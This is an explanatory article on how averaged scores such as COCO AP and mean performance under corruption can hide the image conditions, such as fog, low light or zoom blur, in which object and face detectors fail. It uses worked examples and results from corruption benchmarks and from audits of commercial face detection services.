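# How averaged precision scores hide the image conditions in which object detectors fail

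## What do average precision and corruption benchmarks measure?

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding and naming things in images. An object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "bicycle" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to detect pedestrians, and emergency agencies use them to search drone footage for missing people.

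Researchers mostly compare detectors by a single number, average precision (AP), which they compute on a fixed collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Those photographs tend to be clean and well exposed. To learn how well a detector works in fog, blur or sensor noise, researchers add these effects to the same photographs with software, compute AP again for each effect, and average the results into a second number. Both numbers are averages of other averages, so what went into them determines how far they support a judgement about a single condition, such as thick fog.

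### Average precision

A detector almost never draws exactly the same box as a human annotator, so an evaluator needs a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines IoU on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A square box moved sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of only 0.5 with the original.

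The traditional threshold is also 0.5. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object of the right class reaches that value, and any other box counts as an error. Each real object can match only one box, so a second box around the same pedestrian is an error too. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds.

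Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum score a box needs to be accepted. At a high threshold, only the highest-scoring boxes remain, so precision is usually high and recall low. Lowering the threshold lets in more boxes, some of them correct. The survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) describes how detections are evaluated one class at a time and ranked by confidence, highest first. AP summarizes the results across all thresholds as a single number, the area under the curve of precision against recall.

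Take a test set with four real pedestrians and a detector that returns five boxes. In order of confidence they are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Going down the list gives these values:

| Boxes accepted | Latest box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
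| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The raw curve zigzags because precision falls at every wrong box and rises at the next correct one. Evaluators smooth it by interpolation, taking at each level of recall the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. Here the interpolated precision is 1 at recall 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.75 at recall 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, since the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. Each step is 0.25 wide, so the area under the curve is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or about 0.69.

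The most widely used method comes from Microsoft COCO, a dataset of photographs with 80 object classes. It averages the interpolated precision at 101 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 (*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2023). In the example, precision is 1 at the first 51 levels, 0.75 at the next 25 and 0 at the last 25, so the average is again 0.69.

COCO then averages twice more. It repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds (0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95), which rewards detectors that place their boxes tightly. Suppose the three correct boxes above have IoUs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61, in order of confidence. All three count as correct at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.60, so AP is 0.69. From 0.65 to 0.75 only the first two count, and AP drops to 0.50. From 0.80 to 0.90 only the first counts, and AP is 0.25. At 0.95 none count, and AP is zero. The mean of the ten values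 is 0.43. The same five boxes therefore score 0.69 by the older measure, written AP50, and 0.43 by the COCO measure, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

The last average is over the classes, which all have equal weight. Many writers call the result mean average precision (mAP), but its name in COCO is AP. Papers usually give it as a percentage. COCO also has separate scores for small, medium and large objects, because 41% of its objects are small and 24% are large.

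AP covers all confidence thresholds, but a detector in the field runs at only one, its operating point. In the example, the detector finds half the pedestrians with no false alarms at one threshold, and three quarters of them at a lower threshold, where one box in four is a false alarm. The AP of 0.69 doesn't describe the detector's performance at either threshold. AP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If fog halved every score without changing their order, AP would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold might report nothing.

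### Distribution shift and deliberate damage

The test images used to compute a detector's AP usually come from the same source as its training images. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) gives an example from search and rescue. The two standard datasets for spotting people from drones, HERIDAL and SARD, were collected in calm, clear, well-lit conditions, while agencies launch real searches after floods, during wildfires, in storms and at night.

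Photographing bad weather is a slow way to study such a shift. Someone has to label the new pictures, and the streets and people usually change along with the weather. A corruption benchmark avoids these problems by reusing a labelled test set. A program imitates one kind of damage on every image at several graded strengths, and the original labels are kept. Because every damaged image has an undamaged version, a fall in the score comes from the damage and not from a harder scene. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a corruption function *h* changes the distribution of the images from P(X) to P(h(X)) but leaves the right answer for each image unchanged.

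Object detectors are scored partly on where they place their boxes, so a corruption that moves parts of an image can make the annotated boxes inaccurate. Elastic transformation does this by stretching and squeezing small regions of the image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the annotated boxes do not warp with the picture, so part of the measured drop in score comes from a mismatch between image and label. Fog, noise and most other corruptions change only appearance and leave the boxes valid.

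Corruptions at the same severity level, on the scale from 1 to 5, can alter an image by very different amounts. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level of the common corruptions changes COCO images, using among other measures the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower value in decibels means a stronger change. At level 3, the ratio is 15.8 decibels for Gaussian noise and 26.7 for JPEG compression. By this measure, elastic transformation even alters images less at level 3 (18.7 decibels) than at level 2 (12.8 decibels).

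Equalising the amount of pixel change across corruptions would not help much either. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) compared the size of the pixel changes with the loss of detection performance and found no simple relation. Fog and brightness changes alter nearly every pixel but preserve local structure. Impulse noise flips only a few scattered pixels to extreme values, yet it reduces detection performance drastically.

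Some newer benchmarks tie severity to a physical quantity instead. The three low-light levels in *AegisBench* correspond to exposure losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. A reader can compare these figures with the exposure a real camera loses at dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that their scale orders the levels within one corruption but does not make different corruptions equally hard.

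### From ImageNet-C to a benchmark for detectors

The standard design goes back to image classification, the simpler task of giving a whole picture one label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large classification dataset, and applied 15 corruptions at five severities each. The result, ImageNet-C, has 75 conditions. The corruptions fall into four groups:

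- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

The damage varies from image to image where possible, so no two pictures get the same fog pattern. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions because the aim is to test how a model performs on types of damage that were absent from its training data. The test corruptions do not include rain or night.

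To sum up 75 error rates, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a corruption error. For a classifier *f* and a corruption *c*, it adds up the error rates *E* over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the common baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Each model's error on a corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others for every model. AlexNet therefore always scores 100. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error (mCE), given in per cent, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much stronger network with 50 layers, scored 76.7, meaning its errors on damaged images were on average about 77% of AlexNet's. On clean images it made only 55% as many errors (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost a good part of its lead on damaged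 images. The relative mCE subtracts each model's clean error first, to measure only the decline in accuracy caused by the corruption.

Using a single score, with a fixed formula and a fixed, varied set of corruptions, makes it harder to pick favourable conditions after the fact. Hendrycks and Dietterich also hoped that progress on such a varied set would indicate general robustness. But they define corruption robustness as average performance across corruptions weighted by their approximate real-world frequency, while mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, by convention rather than from measured frequencies. A model would therefore get the same mCE whether its camera was in a warehouse or on a snowplough.

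Later in 2019, Michaelis and colleagues extended the design to object detection. They adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them, again at five severities, to the test images of PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain general photographs, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. They set aside four more corruptions for developers to use while tuning their models. Their evaluation code became part of mmdetection, one of the most widely used detection toolboxes.

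Their main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). Write P for the dataset's usual measure, which is AP50 on PASCAL VOC and COCO-style AP on the other two, and P with indices *c* and *s* for its value under corruption *c* at severity *s*. With 15 corruptions at five severities there are 75 such values, and

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

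The second quantity, the relative performance under corruption (rPC), is the share of the clean score that remains under corruption. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and reports rPC beside it, which is sensible because a detector can also have a higher rPC if its clean score is low. Unlike mCE, mPC is a plain mean of 75 AP scores and involves no baseline model.

On COCO, each of the 75 scores in that mean is itself an average over 80 classes and ten IoU thresholds. One mPC value therefore summarizes 60,000 precision-recall curves, computed on 375,000 corrupted images.

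The 2019 results were all bad, and the table shows some of them. A detector's backbone is the network that turns pixels into features, and its head turns those features into boxes.

| Test data | Detector and backbone | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO (AP) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
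| COCO (AP) | Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| COCO (AP) | Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| COCO (AP) | Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Cityscapes (AP) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, a widely used detector at the time, lost half of its AP on corrupted COCO images and two thirds on corrupted Cityscapes images. Its clean scores on the two datasets were almost identical, so they could not have been used to predict the larger loss on Cityscapes' street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

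They also found that gains from a stronger backbone carried over to damaged images better than gains from a better head. Replacing ResNet-50 with the largest ResNeXt backbone added 5.0 points of clean AP and 5.2 points of mPC. Cascade R-CNN, which improves the head, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on damaged ones. They argue that a better head cannot recover information the backbone has already lost.

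Clean scores have risen a good deal since those detectors came out, but newer detectors are still sensitive to image corruption. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three recent detectors from the fast YOLO family and the transformer-based RT-DETR all lose mAP steadily as corruption severity rises on COCO. Yang and colleagues report that YOLOv8s, a small YOLO detector, scores 46.1 AP on clean COCO images and 25.5 on corrupted ones. It therefore keeps 55% of its clean score, which is within the range of the 2019 models.

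### Averaged scores in 2025 and 2026

Papers still usually report results as averages of this kind. *Suppress and Diversify*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a training method that favours internal features that change little when an image is corrupted. Its detection table gives one clean and one corrupted score for each of seven detectors, and the method raises the corrupted average by between 0.5 and 2.2 points. For Faster R-CNN, that average rises from 17.5 to 18.2. The 2019 benchmark had already reported 18.2 for a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone and no special training. The gap between that score and the newer paper's 17.5 baseline is presumably due to a different training run or software version. It is hard to conclude much from differences of well under a point between such averages, and the averages don't show which corruptions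 the differences came from.

mPC can also mean different quantities in different papers. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on infrared images and reports a headline mPC of 75.08 for a version of Faster R-CNN that blends the weights of two models, against 56.40 for ordinary fine-tuning. This mPC uses AP50 and covers 14 corruptions, leaving out glass blur because it lacked a fast implementation. It also uses only one severity per dataset, level 5 on one and level 2 on the other, so it can't be compared with an mPC from COCO. Helpfully, the paper also reports the score for each corruption.

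*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests 3D detectors for driving that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. It applies 16 kinds of corruption to their input at three severities, including crashed cameras and missing laser returns. Its mean Resilience Score is the average share of clean accuracy that a model keeps, which is algebraically rPC with a different accuracy measure. Is-Fusion, the detector with the best clean score, kept 62.1%, while CMT, which scored slightly lower on clean data, kept 67.2%. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, also averages scores across 40 conditions and compares models by the share of the clean score they keep.

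*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) condenses its results further. Its abstract reports an average gain of 4.03 AP under corruption, taken over two datasets, two detectors and three object classes. Each damaged scan in the test set received one of six corruptions, and AP was computed once over the whole mixture, so readers cannot recover separate scores for rain or snow from the average. The paper does give results for the twelve combinations behind the mean. In one of them, pedestrians on the ONCE dataset with the PointRCNN detector, AP under corruption fell by 0.32 points.

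*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 61 object detectors, uses the lowest mAP that a detector reaches under any corruption at a given severity as its main robustness score, rather than the mean, which it reports in an appendix. Both scores lead to the same broad findings, but their levels are very different. At severity 3, the worst-case scores are very low for every detector, although mAP remains reasonable under most corruptions. The worst-case scores are so low because the detectors seem to fail completely under a few kinds of motion blur and fog.

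## How can an average hide a failure?

When an average covers many conditions, each one counts for so little that a total failure in one barely changes the score. An average can also hide a failure when better results in other conditions offset it, or when the weights barely reflect the conditions in which the detector will be used.

### How much one failure moves the mean

On COCO, mean performance under corruption (mPC) gives equal weight to 60,000 AP values, one for each combination of class, IoU threshold and condition. Suppose that a detector has an AP of 0.30 for every class in every condition, and that one part of this performance then drops to zero:

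| What drops from 0.30 to zero | Share of mPC | New mPC |
|---|---|---|
| One class in one condition | 1/6,000 | 0.29995 |
| One class in all conditions | 1/80 | 0.29625 |
| All classes in one condition | 1/75 | 0.296 |
| All classes under one corruption, at all five severities | 1/15 | 0.280 |

A detector that finds nothing in the densest fog loses 0.004 from its average, or 0.4 points on the usual percentage scale. Gaps of this size separate real detectors. In their 2019 tests on COCO, Michaelis and colleagues measured an mPC of 18.2 for Faster R-CNN and 17.8 for RetinaNet, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. From these averages alone, a reader can't tell whether RetinaNet is slightly weaker in every condition or just as good in 74 conditions and detects nothing in the other.

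Averaging over classes matters at least as much for safety. "Person" is one of COCO's 80 classes, so if a detector stopped recognising people in every corrupted image, its mPC would fall by less than 0.4 points in this example.

Averaging AP over IoU thresholds can hide the difference between missed objects and loose boxes. Two detectors that never raise a false alarm can both have a COCO AP of about 0.5, even though one finds every object and the other finds only half. The first draws loose boxes, each with an IoU of only 0.74, so its AP is 1 at the five thresholds up to 0.70 and 0 at the five above. The second draws almost perfect boxes around the objects it finds, so its AP is about 0.5 at all ten thresholds.

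When an average covers fewer conditions, each failure changes it more, but a serious failure can still be hard to see. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested the detector YOLOv11 on the SARD drone images under nine corruptions at three severities. In low light its recall was 0.184 at the mildest level, 0.007 at the next and zero at the last. They averaged the losses only within families of related corruptions, such as flood or storm, but the mean recall over all 27 conditions works out at 0.54, or 0.60 without low light. The low-light failures therefore lower the mean by only 0.06, and a reader who saw only the 0.54 could not tell that the detector found no one in one of the conditions.

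### Gains that offset losses

In an arithmetic mean, a point gained in one condition cancels a point lost in any other, so a detector's fall from 60 to 50 counts the same as a fall from 10 to zero. Statisticians who combine several indicators into one index call this property compensability. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) list it among the drawbacks of the arithmetic mean, and Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) distinguish compensatory indices from non-compensatory ones, in which a good value cannot simply make up for a bad one.

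*GIFT* (2026) compares ways of adapting DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, to object detection. The detectors are trained on driving photographs taken on clear days and tested in four harder conditions. The average AP50 over the four is 54.1 with DINOv2's weights frozen and 54.3 with SoMA, a method that adjusts those weights slightly. Although the averages are nearly equal, SoMA is worse in three of the four conditions, by 2.5 points in daytime fog, 1.5 in rain at dusk and 0.2 on clear nights. Its average is higher because it gains 5.0 points in rain at night.

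The more conditions a benchmark averages over, the more easily small gains in the others can offset a failure in one. Suppose one detector scores 30 AP in dense fog and another scores zero. If the benchmark has 75 conditions, the second detector can match the first's average by scoring 30/74, or about 0.41 points, higher in each of the other 74. A slightly better backbone could easily produce that gain.

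### Equal weights

Giving every condition the same weight implies that all of them matter equally, which is rarely true of any particular use. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RT-SDGOD*, tested fast detectors on the same driving dataset and included clear days in the average. Two of the detectors, LW-DETR-M and DEIM-L, came out half a point apart:

| Condition | Test images | LW-DETR-M (AP50) | DEIM-L (AP50) | Difference |
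|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,313 | 61.1 | 64.1 | −3.0 |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 49.1 | 50.3 | −1.2 |
| Daytime fog | 3,775 | 42.0 | 43.0 | −1.0 |
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | 47.1 | 43.6 | +3.5 |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | 29.0 | 24.8 | +4.2 |
| Mean, equal weights | | 45.7 | 45.2 | +0.5 |
| Mean, weighted by images | | 49.5 | 50.3 | −0.8 |

Rainy night images make up less than 6% of the test set but account for 20% of the weight in the mean when all conditions count equally. Weighting each condition by its number of images moves DEIM-L into first place.

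The weighted mean isn't more correct, however. Clear nights make up 59% of the images because of how the dataset was assembled, and few cars do most of their driving at night. Weights taken from a dataset can also nearly erase a rare condition. Michaelis and colleagues wanted to compare weather conditions in BDD100K, a large collection of real driving scenes, but found only 13 foggy images in its validation set. They left fog out because 13 images were too few to be representative. Had they pooled the whole set into one score, a detector that detected nothing in fog would have scored almost as well as one that worked there. Useful weights have to come from an estimate of how often the system will encounter each condition in its planned use.

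### Opposite trends across severity

Two detectors can have similar mean scores across severities even when one handles mild damage well and the other handles severe damage well. In a clear example from 2019, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN separately on ordinary Cityscapes street photographs, on stylized versions of them, and on both. To stylize a photograph, they replaced its texture with that of a randomly chosen painting, which pushes the detector to rely on shapes.

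They then tested the three models on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the dataset with realistic artificial fog at three densities. An attenuation coefficient β sets the density, and the share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly from a distance *x* is e^(−βx). At 50 metres, that share is 78% in light fog, 61% in medium fog and 37% in dense fog.

| Fog (β per metre) | Ordinary images (AP) | Stylized images (AP) | Both (AP) |
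|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Light (0.005) | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Medium (0.01) | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Dense (0.02) | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Mean of the three fog levels | 24.7 | 24.5 | 29.4 |

The model trained on ordinary images and the model trained on stylized images differ by 0.2 points when their scores are averaged over the fog levels. But the ordinary model leads by 4.0 points in light fog and trails by 3.8 in dense fog. It loses 11.5 points between light and dense fog, while the stylized model loses only 3.7. The averages therefore don't show that the stylized model is the better choice for a road with frequent dense fog, and the ordinary model for one with only light mist.

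An average over more conditions can still hide a failure. Over all 75 conditions of the corrupted Cityscapes benchmark, the stylized model has an mPC of 14.7 and the ordinary model 12.2. A buyer who chose by mPC would get the stylized model, which is 4.0 points worse than the ordinary model in light fog and 7.9 points worse in clear weather.

The third model, trained on both kinds of image, scores highest of the three at every fog level, so any average with positive weights ranks it first. Changing the weights can change the order of two detectors only if each scores higher than the other in at least one condition.

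### The difference between two means

All these examples follow from one identity. Let *A* and *B* with index *c* be the scores of two detectors in condition *c*, and let *d* be the difference between them. With *n* conditions,

$$\bar{A}-\bar{B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\left(A_c-B_c\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}d_c$$

The difference between two models' average scores is the mean of their differences in each condition, but it does not determine how widely those differences vary. In the Foggy Cityscapes example, the differences between the ordinary and the stylized model are +4.0, +0.4 and −3.8. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 3.2, so the typical gap at a single fog level is many times larger than the gap between the averages.

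Sometimes the spread is small and the mean describes every condition fairly well. On corrupted Cityscapes images, the method proposed in *GIFT* has an mPC 7.9 points higher than Cauvis, an earlier method for adapting the same network. It improves on Cauvis under all 15 corruptions, by between 3.4 points for zoom blur and 10.0 for snow. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Faster R-CNN stronger backbones. Except for the blurs, each corruption lowered the score by about the same number of points regardless of the clean score, so a better backbone helped by a similar amount under most corruptions.

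In the SARD results, Faster R-CNN has an average recall of 0.57 over 27 conditions (nine corruptions at three severities each), and YOLOv11 has 0.54. Yet when the three severities of each corruption are averaged, YOLOv11 has the higher recall under six of the nine, though by at most 0.05. Faster R-CNN has the higher overall average because it leads by 0.24 under the warm haze of firelight, 0.12 in dust and 0.10 in low light. A fire service that saw only the overall averages, or only the number of corruptions under which each detector led, would not learn that the gap between them is widest in firelit haze.

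### What a mean guarantees about the worst condition

The worst condition cannot score higher than the mean. The mean also sets a lower limit on that condition's score. This limit is the one that matters for safety, but it is very weak.

Assume that no corruption raises a detector's score above its clean score *P*. This is nearly always true, though light rain did raise YOLOv11's recall on SARD from 0.891 to 0.893. The worst score is lowest when all the other conditions score as high as they can, so

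$$P_{\min}\;\ge\; n\cdot\mathrm{mPC}-(n-1)\,P_{\text{clean}}\;=\;P_{\text{clean}}\left[1-n\,(1-\mathrm{rPC})\right]$$

where rPC is the share of the clean score that remains on average under corruption. The right-hand side is above zero only if rPC is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For 75 conditions, a detector would have to keep more than 98.7% of its clean score before its average could rule out a complete failure in one of them. The most robust detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO in 2019, Hybrid Task Cascade, kept 64.7%.

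By the same reasoning, at most *n*(1 − rPC) conditions could have a score of zero. That is 26 of the 75 for Hybrid Task Cascade. For Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, it is 37 on COCO and 49 on Cityscapes. The averages are consistent with that many failures, although these detectors didn't actually fail in so many conditions.

Actual scores can be close to the worst case that an average allows, or far from it. On corrupted Cityscapes images, *GIFT* reports an average AP50 of 15.4 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, whose clean score is 42.2. With that average, up to nine of the 15 corruptions could have scores of zero. The lowest score is actually 0.5, under Gaussian noise, and four others are below 2.5. The paper's new method has an average of 43.5 and a clean score of 62.7, so up to four corruptions could have scores of zero, but its lowest score is 19.2, under zoom blur. That score is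 itself a mean over five severities, so the score under the strongest zoom blur may be well below it.

Publishing the lowest score next to the mean would reveal a failure more reliably than publishing the standard deviation, because the lowest of *n* scores can lie as far as √(*n* − 1) standard deviations below their mean. For 75 conditions, that is 8.6 standard deviations.

### When an average is the right summary

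An average is a good basis for a decision if its weights match the planned use and if better performance in one condition makes up for worse performance in another.

A weighted mean across conditions is easier to interpret for recall than for AP. If each condition is weighted by its share of the objects that the system will encounter, the weighted mean recall equals the share of all objects that it will find. Zhang and colleagues report that RF-DETR-L, a fast detector, misses 8.6% of objects on clear days and 28.6% in daytime fog. A vehicle that encounters 90% of its objects on clear days and 10% in daytime fog would then miss 0.9 × 8.6% + 0.1 × 28.6% = 10.6% of them, provided that its surroundings resemble the test images. A mean of AP scores has no such direct interpretation, because AP is computed by ranking all detections in a test set together. The AP of two pooled sets is therefore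 generally not the weighted mean of their separate APs.

Whether accuracy in some conditions can make up for failures in others depends on the task. A city that uses cameras to estimate yearly traffic needs only the total, so cars missed in fog matter little if the count is accurate on the many clear days. But if a car's detector misses a pedestrian at night, its accuracy at noon does not make up for the miss.

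Averages are also useful for studying many detectors at once. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that detectors with transformer backbones generally hold up better under corruption than those with convolutional ones, on both mean and worst-case scores. The worst-case scores were too low to support much of a conclusion about whether detectors that are robust to corruption are also robust to deliberate attacks.

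Even with correct weights, an average can mislead if the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to recall. Suppose a rescue team flies equally often by day and by night and passes over each missing person ten times. One detector has a recall of 0.45 at all hours. Another has 0.90 by day and zero at night, so its average is also 0.45. If the passes were independent, the first detector would find a person at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%, at any hour. The second would find practically everyone by day and no one at night. Real passes over the same spot are not independent, since a person hidden by a tree may stay hidden, so the first detector would do less well than this. Extra passes still wouldn't help the second detector at night.

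## How large are the differences between corruptions in practice?

A detector can perform almost normally under one corruption and fail completely under another. In a 2026 test on drone images, a detector that found 89% of the people in clear pictures still found 86% in heavy rain, but none in low light. Most detectors do badly under the same corruptions, so the choice of detector usually matters less than the condition. But the gap between two detectors in one condition can be many times larger than the gap between their averages.

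An audit of commercial face detection services and a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones give the clearest view of these differences.

### Commercial face detection

Many companies use a cloud service to detect faces instead of building their own detector. They send it photos, and it returns boxes around the faces. Customers can't see how the service works or what images the provider trained it on, so its weaknesses can only be found through outside tests.

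Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested three such services, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They also tested three academic face detectors with public code, called MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They used 66,662 photos from four datasets:

- Adience: 14,919 snapshots, each cropped to one centred face
- UTKFace: 22,105 photos, also cropped to one face
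- Casual Conversations (CCD): 21,444 stills from videos of actors
- MIAP: 8,194 everyday scenes, often with several people

The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to every photo at five severities. Including the clean originals, each system processed 5,066,312 images. The published paper dates the queries to July 2021, while an earlier version dates them to May. Computing and service fees came to about $17,500, which is low for an audit of this size.

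The datasets had no hand-drawn boxes around the faces, so Dooley and colleagues treated each system's output on the clean photo as the correct answer and computed COCO-style AP for the damaged copies against it. This score measures stability, not accuracy. A system loses no points for missing a face in both the clean photo and the damaged copy, but it does lose points for finding a face only in the damaged copy. A detector that drew the same box on every photo would get a perfect score. A low score still means that the damage changed the system's output.

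These are the corruptions under which each system's output was most and least stable:

| Photos | Most stable under | Least stable under |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | pixelation (Google); brightness (the other five) | snow (Google); shot noise (Microsoft); impulse noise (the other four) |
| CCD | glass blur (all six) | zoom blur (all six) |
| MIAP | JPEG compression (Google); glass blur (Microsoft); brightness (the other four) | zoom blur (all six) |
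| UTKFace | JPEG compression (Google); brightness (the other five) | impulse noise (TinaFace); shot noise (YOLO5Face); elastic transformation (the other four) |

Zoom blur was the worst corruption for all six systems on CCD and MIAP, but for none of them on Adience or UTKFace, probably because the photos are composed differently. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving toward the scene while the shutter is open, so it smears points away from the centre of the image, and the smear gets longer toward the edges. With a zoom of 20%, a point 400 pixels from the centre moves 80 pixels, which is more than the width of many faces in the background of a street scene. A face that fills the middle of a cropped portrait is smeared much less.

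On the Adience dataset, some form of noise was the worst corruption for five of the systems, while snow was the worst for Google's. A customer who had tested only Amazon's or Microsoft's service could not have predicted this difference.

### How much worse is the worst corruption?

The table ranks the corruptions but does not give the size of the differences. These can be estimated from an earlier paper on the same photos, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), which covered only the commercial services. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the damaged photo than in the clean one. This measure ignores where the boxes are, so they checked it by drawing boxes by hand on 772 photos. Its correlation with ordinary precision was 0.91.

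Averaged over the three services and all 75 conditions, the face count changed in about 19% of the Adience photos and about 9% of the CCD and UTKFace photos. Behind these averages are very large differences between corruptions. The paper reports them as odds ratios, where the odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error. Dividing the ratio for a service's worst corruption by the ratio for its mildest gives these values:

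| Photos | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 17 (Gaussian noise, brightness) | 43 (shot noise, brightness) | 27 (snow, pixelation) |
| CCD | 374 (zoom blur, glass blur) | 83 (zoom blur, brightness) | 217 (zoom blur, glass blur) |
| MIAP | 9 (zoom blur, brightness) | 10 (zoom blur, glass blur) | 9 (zoom blur, JPEG) |
| UTKFace | 17 (shot noise, brightness) | 29 (shot noise, brightness) | 12 (contrast, JPEG) |

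If a service makes errors on 2% of photos under its mildest corruption, an odds ratio of 9 means an error rate of about 16% under its worst, and an odds ratio of 43 means about 47%.

Elastic transformation was the worst corruption by AP for all three commercial services on UTKFace, but by face count it ranked only third for Google, fourth for Amazon and fifth for Microsoft. So the services still found most of the faces, but in slightly different places. As on COCO, the reference boxes don't warp with the photo, so a detector can score lower even when it correctly locates the warped face. Zoom blur, by contrast, was the worst corruption on CCD and MIAP by both measures, so it did change how many faces the services found.

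On Adience, Microsoft and Google have similar average scores but opposite weaknesses. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, report averages over all corruptions of 87.6% for Microsoft and 86.2% for Google. Each is the mean of the precision on each image, again measured against the output on clean photos. In the 2021 face counts, however, Google's odds of an error were 6.7 times as high in snow as in Gaussian noise, while Microsoft's were 5.0 times as high in Gaussian noise as in snow.

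The three kinds of noise were the three worst corruptions for both Amazon and Microsoft on Adience, while Google's four worst were snow, fog, changed contrast and frost. Dooley and colleagues suggest that Google may clean noise from photos before it looks for faces, but they could not inspect how the service works. Google's service might have been a better choice than Microsoft's for a customer with grainy indoor cameras, but a worse one for a customer with cameras on a ski slope.

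The ranking also depended on the dataset. Amazon's service made fewer errors than Microsoft's on CCD and UTKFace but more on Adience and MIAP. On Adience, two academic models had the highest and lowest averages of all six systems, MogFace at 92.8% and TinaFace at 54.9%. On the everyday scenes in MIAP, all three academic models scored between 70% and 77%, below every commercial service. TinaFace's scores may understate what the full model can do, because Dooley and colleagues ran it without one of its usual components, which their file format didn't support.

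### Lighting, people and later steps

The CCD dataset also has labels for the lighting in each scene, which was not simulated. In the 2021 paper, the services' average error rate under corruption was 7.8% for brightly lit people and 12.5% for dimly lit ones. The extra errors came mainly from noise and some of the weather effects, while many other corruptions did about the same harm in both lighting conditions. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time to well-lit photos will therefore miss that two conditions together can be worse than either would suggest alone.

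Dooley and colleagues designed their audits mainly to compare groups of people. On CCD, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin, and it rose with age on every dataset. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps between corruptions, but they matter because they affect the same people every time.

Detection errors carry over into whatever uses the boxes. Amazon's service also estimated gender, and got it wrong for 9.1% of the clean CCD photos. The error rate averaged 21.6% over all the corruptions. It was highest under zoom blur, at 61%, and was 32% under Gaussian noise, but under glass blur and elastic transformation it did not differ detectably from the rate on clean photos.

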